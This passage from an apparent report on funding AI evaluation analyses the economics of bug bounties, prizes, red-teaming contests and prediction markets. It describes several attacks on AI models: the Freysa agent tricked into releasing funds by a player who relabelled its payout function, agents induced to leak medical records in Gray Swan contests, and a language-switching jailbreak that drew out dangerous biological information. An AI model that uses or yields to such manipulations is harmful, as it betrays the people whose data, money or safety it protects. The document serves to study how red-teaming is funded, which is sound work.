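Each valid finding has become cheaper, but the total bill has more than quadrupled. A company that profits from fixing its own product may be happy to pay it, but a shared fund with a fixed budget will run out of money as it succeeds in finding more flaws. In the second case, only 27% of the money goes to the people who found the flaws, compared with 80% at the Internet Bug Bounty.

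### Deposits, caps and reputation rules

Computer Weekly also quotes Michael Daniel, who runs the industry group Cyber Threat Alliance, recommending lower rewards. To make the $1 report unprofitable, the company would have to cut its $500 reward to $50, and few skilled researchers would spend days on a difficult flaw for $50.

A deposit is a more precise tool. Suppose the sender pays a deposit D and loses it if the report is invalid. The profit disappears when:

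0.02 × $500 − $1 − 0.98 × D = 0, so D ≈ $9.20

A researcher who is right half the time would lose an average of $4.60 in deposits per report, which is small compared with the expected reward of $250. The deposit works by discouraging bad reports, since it would cover little of the cost of triage. If 19 out of 20 senders lost their $9.20, the company would collect about $175 towards the $1,000 cost of finding the valid report.

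Deposits have to rise with the reward. At the same odds, a $50,000 reward would need a deposit of about $1,020, which many honest testers couldn't afford to risk. They would also have to trust whoever judges the report, because a company that wrongly rejected it could save the reward and perhaps keep the deposit. The platform Cantina reduces this risk by refunding deposits on reports that it rejects but considers sincere (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*), although AI can make a careless report look sincere.

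Other platforms limit how many reports people can send. Immunefi allows new accounts one report a day until they earn their first payment. That would limit the spammer in the example above to an expected profit of $9 a day, but the spammer could open more accounts. Bugcrowd therefore checks people's identities before they can enter the bounties it manages. It also slows submissions from accounts with poor records and bans accounts that send ten or more invalid reports.

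Many programmes now screen reporters by reputation. Node.js began requiring a minimum Signal score, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). At first newcomers could still send a limited number of reports. On 19 February the project stopped accepting their reports through HackerOne, and they must now contact its security team through a chat service.

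GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, took a gentler approach. Newcomers may send up to four reports while they build a record, and successful researchers can join an invitation-only programme with much higher rewards.

| Severity of the flaw | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

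Before these terms took effect in July, the public reward for a critical flaw was $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To qualify for the higher rewards, a researcher must find one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. A newcomer who qualifies with seven low-severity flaws earns $5,250 less for them than an established researcher would.

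Mozilla has instead narrowed what its Firefox bounty pays for. It wants original research that goes beyond what open-source tools and its own processes already find, according to its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). This saves money, but outsiders can't see what Mozilla has already found, so they may not know whether their work will qualify.

Strict rules can also exclude good reports. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian received nothing for reporting leaked private keys, because reviewers wanted proof that the keys could be exploited. GitGuardian would have had to carry out an attack to provide that proof.

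### When entry costs help the attackers

Rules that make honest researchers work harder don't affect attackers, who don't submit reports. The mathematical model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) can show when this matters. In the model, a company's software may contain a severe flaw. The company chooses a release date and its rewards, and then expert researchers and attackers decide how hard to search. A researcher who finds the flaw first receives the reward and some reputation, but if an attacker finds it first, the company suffers a breach. Less skilled researchers look only for minor flaws, which don't interest attackers.

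The chance that a particular expert wins the race depends on how hard everyone searches:

chance of winning = (s − 1)α ÷ (s × [(n − 1)α + mμ])

Here n experts each put in effort α, m attackers each put in effort μ, and s is the total number of people searching. If everyone works equally hard, each person has a 1 in s chance of winning. A higher reward encourages experts to search harder, which makes attackers less likely to win. Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a company with a well-chosen reward does better than one with no bounty.

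Their model doesn't include the cost of reading reports. Oyama and colleagues add that cost, and they also treat deposits, caps and similar rules as a single entry cost that every expert has to pay. Experts join until the expected benefit only just covers the entry cost. The company's costs are then:

total cost = breach damage + rewards + β × total search effort

The last term is the cost of triage. Oyama and colleagues assume that the number of reports rises in proportion to the experts' total effort, and β is the cost of handling the reports that one unit of effort produces. A higher entry cost drives some experts away, which saves the company money on rewards and triage but lets attackers win more often.

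In the main example there are ten attackers, a 50% chance that a severe flaw remains at release, a reward of 20.46 units and a breach cost of 30. When the entry cost rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750, the number of experts falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Those who stay search harder, but total effort still falls from 9.25 to 3.68. Before triage, the company is 1.18 units worse off. It breaks even when the saving on triage equals that loss:

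β = 1.18 ÷ (9.25 − 3.68) ≈ 0.21

| Triage burden (β) | Cost before the new rules | Cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.80 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

Entry costs therefore help the company only if triage is expensive enough. The threshold rises with the cost of a breach, from about 0.12 when a breach costs 10 units to 0.85 when it costs 100. At 100 units, though, the new rules drive away every expert.

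A platform could miss the harm because the programme looks healthier when each remaining expert's chance of winning rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, even though the experts' combined chance of winning falls from about 44% to 20%.

These results don't show that the rules introduced in 2026 were a mistake. In the model, every report comes from genuine searching and none is worthless, so the rules' main benefit, getting rid of spam, is missing. The entry cost is also the same for everyone, whereas a forfeitable deposit costs a careless sender far more than a careful one. Oyama and colleagues prefer filters that remove bad reports without deterring good researchers, if anyone can build them.

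The numbers are also illustrative. Attackers win most of the races in the main example, but in reality they exploit only a few percent of disclosed vulnerabilities. With more plausible chances of winning, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, which makes entry costs easier to justify. Researchers and attackers may not be looking for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite a RAND study in which the overlap was under 1% after 90 days and about 40% after 14 years.

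Another case is a company that adjusts its reward whenever the rules change. In the main example, this company never gains from entry costs, because it can reduce the number of reports by lowering the reward. Events in 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that lower rewards bring fewer reports. AI tools drove the surge in reports without any general rise in rewards, and curl received more reports than ever when it was paying nothing.

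A company can tell that a rule has helped, without knowing β, if the savings on triage and rewards exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. If a rule saves $200,000 a year and the company loses two valid severe reports a year, the rule has helped as long as a breach costs less than $100,000. If a breach costs more, this test is inconclusive.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

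OpenAI's biology bounty avoids a flood of public reports by admitting only people it has approved. Without that restriction, a report that costs $1 to produce would be worth sending whenever its chance of winning the $50,000 reward was better than 1 in 50,000. But the application and the confidentiality agreement are barriers to entry of the kind Oyama and colleagues describe, and someone who wants to misuse the model doesn't have to accept either. Losing good testers to these barriers matters most when the potential harm is very large, as it is here.

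AI developers have an advantage in triage because they can check some claims automatically. If someone claims to have a universal jailbreak, software can try it on the model with a fixed list of questions and grade the answers, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the written report is.

Unlike most software bugs, a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a developer pays for attacks that work at least half the time, and accepts a claim if the attack succeeds in at least 10 of 20 runs. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing, but someone who submits 20 slightly different versions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attack that does work half the time will fail the test about 41% of the time.

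With 100 runs and the same 50% requirement, the weaker attack would almost never pass. But at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of just under $2 per attempt, 100 runs would cost nearly $200, four times as much as the $50 check in the earlier example. A deposit that covered the computing cost would discourage people from resubmitting weak attacks in the hope that one passes by chance, and the developer could refund it when a claim succeeded.

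Other claims need an expert to check them. Software may be able to detect that a model has answered a forbidden question about biology, but not whether the instructions would work in a laboratory. If a specialist charges $1,000 to check a claim and 5% of claims are valid, checking costs $20,000 per valid finding. A bounty program for subtle problems such as deception could spend most of its money on checking.

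Valid findings could also accumulate faster than in ordinary software, because jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently than ordinary bugs. It can be hard to tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, and so whether the second deserves a reward.

But evaluation has uses beyond fixing flaws, such as helping customers choose between models. An independently run bounty could therefore keep accepting findings even when a developer's engineers fall behind. It could publish how many attacks succeeded and how serious they were without releasing the attacks.

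AI testers make it cheaper for everyone to search for flaws, including attackers and developers. A developer has little reason to pay an outsider $500 for a flaw that its AI tools can find for $5. Developers may well follow Mozilla and reserve their bounties for findings that automated testing misses. Companies would then do routine testing themselves, and outsiders couldn't easily check how well it was done. To keep that work independent, a funder would probably have to pay outside testers for their computing and staff time, whether or not they find a flaw.

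## What do prizes and paid competitions pay for?

A prize has a closing date and a fixed total, so the sponsor knows its maximum cost in advance, whereas the cost of a bounty depends on how many valid reports arrive. AI prizes have paid for new tests, attacks on models, and high scores on existing tests.

### Paying for new tests

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered money for tasks on which large language models perform worse than small ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) lists up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Entrants had to build a set of at least 300 questions and explain why the task mattered. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds. They awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no second or grand prize because no submission met the criteria for those. They paid out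 $55,000 of a $250,000 pool, and the other 88 submissions won nothing.

Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models, so they could have chosen questions that only those models happened to get wrong. To guard against this, the organisers reran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task to check the answer key, because an entrant could easily cheat by swapping the true and false labels, which would make larger models score worse.

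The results didn't last long. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested a larger model on the 11 winning tasks and found that performance still got worse with size on only four. The datasets remain public, but the contest had no third round to look for replacements.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI paid for individual questions when they organised Humanity's Last Exam in late 2024. Their $500,000 pool offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that leading models would get wrong. About 13,000 succeeded and went to expert reviewers, and the finished exam has 2,500 questions. Most accepted questions therefore earned no cash, but *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) offered co-authorship to everyone who had a question accepted and listed contributors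 by their number of accepted questions.

The entry rule admitted only questions that current models failed, which was a problem because models very reliably fail questions whose official answers are wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse later estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined conflicted with published research.

SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety ran with money from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, rewarded complete benchmarks. In 2025 it gave three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Two of the winners were AgentDojo, which tests whether outsiders can hijack AI agents, and Cybench, which tests how well agents can hack. Both teams had published their benchmarks in 2024, and government testers were using them before SafeBench announced the winners. The prize may have encouraged some entrants, but it was partly a retroactive reward,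 because other funders had already paid for much of this work.

### Paying for attacks

Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which the public attacks AI models on its site, Gray Swan Arena (unrelated to the ranking company Arena). AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provided $171,800 for a contest in March and April 2025, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Participants tried to make AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces break their own rules, for example by leaking medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

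That comes to less than $3 per successful attack, but many of the successes overlapped. The contest had 968 combinations of 44 scenarios and 22 models, and people broke each combination an average of 64 times. Gray Swan and AISI kept up to five good attacks per combination to build a benchmark of 4,700 attacks. They used it to test 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. They planned to keep the leaderboard private and refresh it through later contests, so that developers couldn't train against a published list.

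Gray Swan held similar contests in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also paying for a larger three-week contest.

Developers have a reason to keep paying because each new model has to be attacked to find its weaknesses, and successful attacks help them improve it. But this means they sponsor tests of their own products, as in the developer-pays model. The 2025 contest provided some protection against favouritism by having software judge each attack first and letting participants appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. The organisers also published success rates for named models.

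The success rates are less reliable for ranking models. OpenAI's o3 entered the contest late, after participants had practiced for weeks, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have made it look weaker than it was. Participants also chose which agents to attack and how hard to try. A contest is a good way to collect attacks, but a fair comparison requires a separate test in which every model faces the same attacks.

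### Paying for scores on a fixed test

ARC Prize rewards people who build AI systems that can solve unfamiliar puzzles. In older versions of its test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) traces the contest back to 2020, when a $20,000 competition drew 913 teams. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the test, and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop relaunched the contest in 2024 with their own money (ARC Prize, 2025).

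| Year | Advertised prizes | Teams | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over $1 million | 1,430 | $125,000 |
| 2025 | $1 million | 1,455 | Over $130,000 |
| 2026 | $2 million | 8,466 | Nearly $1 million |

The gap between the advertised and awarded sums comes mostly from grand prizes that nobody won. In 2025, for instance, a $700,000 prize required a score of 85%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the best score was 24%. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and the winner reached 91.25%. A separate $700,000 prize for a perfect score on the newer, interactive version of the test is still unclaimed and carries over to the next contest.

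This money pays for research on AI systems much more than for independent evaluation. Entrants' programs run without internet access, so ARC Prize's 2026 rules exclude the commercial models that most people use. The foundation behind the contest tests those separately. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, says that one such test, on the interactive puzzles, cost $26,000, slightly more than the $25,000 the foundation paid for the top score in 2025.

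A fixed test also becomes less useful as models train on its puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colours correctly even though the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned the test. They concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. Somebody has to keep writing new puzzles, and the prizes for high scores don't pay for that. The foundation plans a fourth version of the test for early 2027.

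### How much effort does a prize buy?

Economists often treat a contest as a lottery in which effort buys tickets. Suppose ten equally skilled people compete for a single prize of $100,000. Each person's chance of winning is their own spending, including the value of their time, divided by everyone's spending. If the other nine spend S between them, a person who spends x can expect:

expected gain = $100,000 × x ÷ (x + S) − x

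An extra dollar of spending adds $100,000 × S ÷ (x + S)² to a person's expected winnings, so it is worth spending more until that figure falls to $1. Because all ten people are alike, S = 9x:

$100,000 × 9x ÷ (10x)² = 1, so x = $9,000

Ten people each spend $9,000 for a one-in-ten chance at $100,000. That chance is worth $10,000, so each expects to gain $1,000. Together they put in $90,000 of effort. No one can do better by changing only their own spending. For example, if one person spends $8,000 or $10,000 while the other nine still spend $9,000, that person's expected gain falls to about $989.

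In this model, a prize never draws out more effort than it costs, and some of that effort is duplicated. A sponsor who already knows the best tester would do better to hire that person. Prizes make sense when the sponsor doesn't know who is best or wants many people to try different approaches.

Fixed costs reduce the number of entrants. With n entrants, each expects to gain $100,000 ÷ n² before fixed costs, or $1,000 if there are ten. If everyone must first spend $2,000 learning the rules and setting up software, each of the ten would expect to lose $1,000, so some stay away. Seven entrants can expect $2,041 each, just enough to cover the fixed cost, but eight can expect only $1,563. The seven spend about $12,200 each on the contest itself, or $85,700 in all. The sponsor loses little total effort, but it has seven testers instead of ten, which matters if different people find different flaws.

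The same formula implies that a prize must be four times as large to attract twice as many people. Gray Swan has done better. Its 2025 contest had more than four times the prize money of a later contest and attracted more than four times as many people. The later contest had a pool of $40,000 and 464 participants, and in both contests the pool came to about $86 per participant. Two contests are little evidence, but Gray Swan's contests are free to enter and offer many smaller prizes, which should make them more attractive than a single large prize.

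Unequal skill discourages everyone except the favourite. Suppose one of the original ten is an expert who can do for $1 the work that costs the others $2, and there are no fixed costs. The expert spends about $24,900 and has a 53% chance of winning. The other nine each cut their spending to about $5,000 and expect to gain less than $300. Total spending falls to about $69,800, but slightly more work gets done because the expert is more efficient. If the $2,000 fixed cost also applies, only three of the nine will enter.

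In ARC Prize 2026, one competitor, Yi-Chia Chen, won about $450,000 of the nearly $1 million awarded. That may be a fair reward for an exceptional entry, but it left 8,465 teams to share the rest, which may discourage teams that want to earn a living from competitions.

Most people also dislike risk, and nine of the ten equal entrants lose their whole $9,000. If each would accept a sure $38,000 instead of a coin toss for $100,000, each would spend about $6,100 under a standard model of risk aversion (constant absolute risk aversion). The sponsor would then get $61,000 of effort instead of $90,000. Dividing the money into more prizes would reduce the risk, but in 2026 ARC Prize set aside $425,000 of a guaranteed $500,000 for the top score on its older test.

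The model leaves out people who enter for other reasons. Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a gaming company, began attacking models on Gray Swan's site for fun and entered more than 1,000 challenges in under a year, according to *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude*. Other entrants have their employers' support. The winning team in ARC Prize 2025 came from the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose engineers had little need for the $25,000 prize.

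This is good for sponsors, who get more work than they pay for. But it means a prize usually supplements an existing income. An independent evaluator with monthly salaries to pay can't rely on a one-in-ten chance of being paid in December.

### Work aimed at the judges

Contestants do what the judges reward, and this can improve the work. At the hacking convention DEF CON in 2024, organisers asked participants to find flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In an account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one winner described starting with an ordinary jailbreak, switching between languages until the model gave dangerous biological information. This earned a small bounty.

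On the second day the organisers added a higher tier for flaws that participants could demonstrate statistically. One participant then asked OLMo about laws that didn't exist, and the model made up their contents. The judges replied that the finding was close to earning a higher reward but needed 20 different prompts. The participant wrote 12 more and won the grand prize for the best single submission. The developer now warns in its published description of OLMo that the model may accidentally give professional advice. Without the new tier and the judges' comments, the contest might have collected only more jailbreaks.

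The organisers also began requiring entries in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This gave participants no reason to look for more ways to get past the safeguards by changing the language, even though that had just worked.

Small choices in how a test is run can matter as much as the judging. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company tripled GPT-5.6's scores by letting the model retain its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with software of this kind and 70.3% under the foundation's standard conditions, according to Faisal. The first score indicates what the model can do with tailored software, and the second allows a comparison with rivals. Entrants will work to raise whichever score a contest pays for.

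Entrants also have to trust the organiser. ARC Prize's rules let it give more or fewer awards at its sole discretion. It had planned a $200,000 bonus for the first solution to reach 85% in 2026, but instead divided $150,000 among four teams. Sharing the money may well have been fairer, but a team counting on the $200,000 would have been disappointed.

### Freysa and prizes funded by the players

All of these contests need a sponsor. Freysa, a game that anonymous developers launched in November 2024, instead raised most of its prize from its players. Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had instructions never to give the money away. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to get it to release the money. The fee began at about $10 and rose by 0.78% with each message. About 70% of each fee went into the prize pool, and the rest went to the developers and to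 buying the game's own token.

The first 481 messages failed. In the 482nd, a player told Freysa that the function for paying out money was for receiving it, then offered a donation. Freysa called the function, which released about $47,000. In all, 195 people played.

The design solved two problems with bounties. Nobody had to read reports, because an attack succeeded only if it moved the money, and the fee made spam expensive, much as a deposit would. By the end a message cost more than $400, so sending one made sense only for someone who thought it had at least about a 1% chance of working.

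But players as a group were bound to lose money, apart from whatever the developers had put in at the start. In the contest model, ten entrants each expect to gain $1,000 when a sponsor provides the $100,000. If the entrants provide it themselves, each puts in $10,000 and expects to lose $9,000. People will play such a game if they enjoy it, overestimate their chances or are much better than everyone else. As weaker players lose money and leave, the stronger ones have less to win.

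The game also tested very little. It produced one successful attack on one agent with unusual instructions, and the players had no reason to measure how often the attack worked or whether other agents had the same weakness. The developers held a few more rounds, including one in which players had to get Freysa to say "I love you", and then turned to other products.

Imitators tried to generalize the idea. JailbreakMe let people attack a range of AI agents for rewards. Teeception, from the blockchain company Nethermind, ran its agents on secure hardware so that their owners couldn't secretly change them to stop anyone from winning the prize. Neither seems to have become an important source of funding for AI evaluation. Entry fees can fund a popular game, but the hospitals and regulators that would benefit from thorough testing don't pay them.

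### Who pays for the next contest?

The foundation behind ARC Prize now relies partly on donors. The donations disclosed in its *Contribute to Open AI Progress* total about $714,000, well below the $2 million in prizes it advertised for 2026. The largest is $100,000 from Google, whose models the foundation tests. Google's share is small enough that the foundation could probably do without it, but the list also shows how much fundraising an annual contest needs. Gray Swan can raise money more easily because developers need its attacks.

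Governments could pay for contests that developers wouldn't. In March 2026 the British research agency ARIA sought a partner to build a permanent arena where anyone can attack multi-agent AI systems, with a prize pool of several million pounds (*Request for Proposal*, 2026). Some crypto networks run contests continuously and pay the prizes in newly created tokens.

A permanent contest could keep up as models change, which CSET notes a single round of red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) cannot do. But it would still leave necessary routine work undone, such as repeating last month's test on this month's model and publishing the result even if nothing has changed. No contest has offered much of a prize for that work.

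## How could a prediction market pay for evaluation?

Prediction markets could in principle pay for routine retesting, because traders can profit from confirming that a model is still safe as well as from finding a flaw. In the simplest markets, each contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on "this month's model will pass last month's safety test" costs 70 cents, which means traders think the chance is about 70%. Someone who has run the test and seen the model pass can buy at 70 cents and expect to collect $1.

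Prediction market prices can be quite accurate. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight.

### Why betting alone raises no money

If a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 70 cents and wins, the trader makes $300 and the sellers lose $300. Before fees, traders' gains and losses add up to zero. If some traders also spend money on testing, the group loses the cost of the tests. Sellers who suspect that a buyer has inside knowledge should refuse to trade, and then the buyer can't recover the cost of the test.

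Some markets avoid this problem because many people bet for fun. Sports made up about 80% of trading on the prediction market Kalshi and 39% on its rival Polymarket through early 2026, according to *Markets That Explain Themselves* by Gensyn, a crypto company that runs its own prediction markets. Few people seem likely to bet for fun on whether a model recommends safe drug doses.

Other markets attract people who want protection against a loss. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, notes that this is why most financial markets exist. If a market has neither group, a sponsor has to subsidize it with money that informed people can win by trading.

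A sponsor can also pay people for taking part. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, funded DAGGRE, a prediction market on foreign events, from 2011 to 2013. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) reports that DAGGRE had about 300 users a month and paid them $3,000 a month in total, with no reward for accuracy. That is about $10 per user each month, which would not buy much testing.

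### Paying for accuracy

Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule makes the subsidy depend on accuracy. The sponsor sets up an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade at a price it calculates from past sales. If it has sold q₁ contracts on the first outcome, q₂ on the second and so on up to n outcomes, its cost function is:

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

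A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a contract on outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, so the prices of all the outcomes add up to $1. The sponsor chooses b. With a larger b, each purchase moves the price less and traders can win more.

The sponsor knows the maximum loss in advance. Before anyone trades, every q is zero and C equals b × ln n. By the close, traders have therefore paid a total of C − b × ln n, and if outcome i happens the sponsor owes them qᵢ:

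sponsor's loss = qᵢ − C + b × ln n

C is always at least as large as qᵢ, so the loss cannot exceed b × ln n. With two outcomes and b = $10,000, the information costs the sponsor at most $10,000 × 0.6931 = $6,931.

Suppose this market asks whether an independent laboratory will find that a medical AI model recommends unsafe doses in more than 1% of cases. The price starts at 50 cents. A pharmacist spends $1,000 testing the model and concludes that the laboratory is 90% likely to find a problem. The pharmacist then buys contracts until the price reaches 90 cents, paying $16,094 for 21,972 contracts.

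| | Laboratory finds a problem | Laboratory finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | $21,972 | $0 |
| Cost of contracts | $16,094 | $16,094 |
| Trading profit | $5,878 | −$16,094 |
| Profit after the $1,000 test | $4,878 | −$17,094 |

The profit in the first column is b × ln(new price ÷ old price), or $10,000 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5). On average the pharmacist can expect:

0.9 × $5,878 − 0.1 × $16,094 = $3,681

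The pharmacist's expected profit after paying for the test is $2,681. It would be the same if the test had given equally strong evidence that the model was safe, so the pharmacist has no financial reason to hope for a bad result.

Traders earn more from better tests. If the pharmacist's test had justified only 60% confidence, the expected trading profit would have been $201, too little to pay for the test. Someone who repeats the same test and gets the same result earns nothing, because the price is already 90 cents. But someone who runs a better test and raises the price to 99 cents earns $953 if the laboratory finds a problem. As Hanson points out, the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between.

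Someone can also earn a little by confirming what traders already expect, which a bounty would not pay for. If traders are 95% sure that a new model will pass an old test, and someone runs the test and becomes 99% sure, that person's expected profit is $247.

The main obstacle for the pharmacist is risk, since few people can put up $16,094 with a one-in-ten chance of losing it all. The pharmacist could instead stop buying when the price reaches 60 cents. This would cost $2,231 and still bring an expected profit of $1,418, enough to pay for the test.

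The $6,931 limit applies if the market opens at even odds. If the sponsor believes there is only a 10% chance of a problem, it can reduce its expected cost to at most $3,251 by opening at 10 cents. But it could then lose up to $23,026 if there is a problem.

Outside investors could carry this risk. Gensyn's *Delphi LMSR technical report* (2025) describes a market in which investors back the market maker and share the trading fees. With a 2% fee, it would take about $347,000 of trading to cover a $6,931 loss. A popular question might attract that much, but a question about an obscure safety test probably wouldn't.

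One real example of a subsidy's cost comes from a trial of Deep Funding, which uses prediction markets to divide grants among open-source software projects. The trial put in about $44,000 and got back about $38,000. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* treats the $6,000 loss as the price of the information, provided that the final prices were more accurate than the opening ones.

A prediction market gives testers more independence than a bounty does, because the developer doesn't approve the traders or decide whether their findings count. Even if the developer funded the subsidy, it couldn't direct the money to testers who flattered it, although it could choose questions it expected to have favorable answers.

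### Forecast many evaluations, carry out a few

In the example, the sponsor has to pay for both the laboratory's test and the subsidy. Once the laboratory reports its result, nobody needs the forecast. A market makes more sense if it can replace most of the official tests.

Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, suggested using forecasts to extend the reach of expensive evaluations, including evaluations of actions that AI systems might take. Traders forecast the results of, say, 100 possible evaluations. After trading closes, the sponsor picks ten at random and carries them out. Traders don't know which ten will be picked, so they have a reason to forecast all 100 carefully. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, compare traders to students who must study every topic because any might be on the exam.

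The simplest way to settle the other 90 markets is to cancel the trades and return everyone's money. But a trader who wants to put $1 into every market then has to lock up $100 until the draw. Yeung and colleagues avoid this with tokens. A trader pays $1 for a bundle of 100 tokens, one for each possible evaluation. If the sponsor carries out ten evaluations, the tokens for those ten pay 10 cents each and the rest pay nothing, so the bundle always returns $1.

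To bet on evaluation 37, the trader splits the token for that evaluation into an "up" token and a "down" token and trades one for the other. If the evaluators give a score of 0.8, "up" pays 8 cents and "down" pays 2 cents. If they never carry out evaluation 37, neither token pays anything, but the trader still gets the dollar back from the ten tokens that pay. The same dollar can therefore back forecasts on all 100 evaluations.

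The draw has to be secret and random. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant reports testing which projects affected the score and finding that changes to the unevaluated ones did not. Anyone who knows in advance which projects won't be evaluated can ignore them.

Evaluating the most worrying models first would also distort prices. Suppose 20% of all models would fail a test, but evaluators mostly pick models with a bad reputation, and 60% of the models they test fail. Traders win or lose money only when a test takes place, so their prices would average about 60%, three times the true rate. Yeung and colleagues' design partly shares this weakness, because a jury may check a project when its price is volatile or when somebody pays for a check.

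### What sampling saves

Testing fewer items also reduces the reward for research. The pharmacist expected a trading profit of $3,681. If the laboratory has only a 10% chance of running its test, the expected profit falls to $368, and a $1,000 test is no longer worthwhile. To restore the incentive, the sponsor has to make b ten times larger.

The table compares three ways to cover 100 models when each official evaluation costs $10,000. The last column assumes that a trader's own research justifies 90% confidence, as the pharmacist's did.

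| | Official evaluations | Maximum subsidy | Total | Most a trader would spend researching one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate all 100, no market | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | n/a |
| Evaluate ten, b = $10,000 | $100,000 | $69,315 | $169,315 | $368 |
| Evaluate ten, b = $100,000 | $100,000 | $693,147 | $793,147 | $3,681 |

The second option is cheap because it mostly collects what traders already know or can find out for a few hundred dollars. If the sponsor wants traders to do serious research, sampling saves only about a fifth of the cost, and 90 of the results are forecasts. With the larger subsidy, sampling is cheaper than evaluating everything only when an official evaluation costs more than about $7,700. Sampling is therefore much more promising for expensive work, such as weeks of expert testing, than for an automated benchmark that costs $800 to run.

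Sampling also favours large operations. Someone who researches one model has a 90% chance of earning nothing, while someone who researches 20 has about a 10% chance.

### An experiment with a single evaluator

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a small test of this idea. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution and added a question about the book's overall reliability. She spent three minutes on each, recording a first guess. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, without knowing which claims she would study. They received a base payment, plus a bonus if they beat the group's average forecast.

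The forecasters did well. Their average prediction had a log score of about −0.5, roughly equivalent to giving a 70% chance to a yes-or-no answer that turned out to be right. Van Nostrand's first guesses scored about −4, roughly equivalent to giving a 5% chance to something that then happened. A second group, recruited from an online platform for casual work, did no better than her guesses, but this group put in less effort, so the comparison is weak evidence of their ability.

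However, the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the value of their time but not the organisers'. A companion post estimates that a dollar spent on forecasters bought 72% as much information as a dollar spent on Van Nostrand, which implies that they provided roughly 87% of the information at 120% of the cost. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have been good value.

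The experiment provides encouraging evidence about accuracy but little evidence about sampling. Van Nostrand researched eight claims, most of the total, so forecasters knew that each claim would probably count. According to the posts, covering more claims than she could check would require proportionally larger rewards. There was also some risk of circularity, because she saw the forecasters' sources, though not their opinions, before reaching her own conclusions.

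The scoring also gave forecasters a reason to keep useful discoveries to themselves, since sharing one helped everyone else and made the group's average harder to beat. Several people wrote detailed comments anyway, but people would probably share less in a market with more money at stake. Traders in an ordinary market have the same reason to stay silent. The pharmacist could take the profit without revealing which doses were wrong, and the public would learn only that the price had risen to 90 cents.

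### Paying for the evidence too

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose paying traders to show their evidence. In their running example, a market lets people bet on which of several language models is best at some task. People can also submit a test question with its correct answer, either alongside a bet or instead of one.

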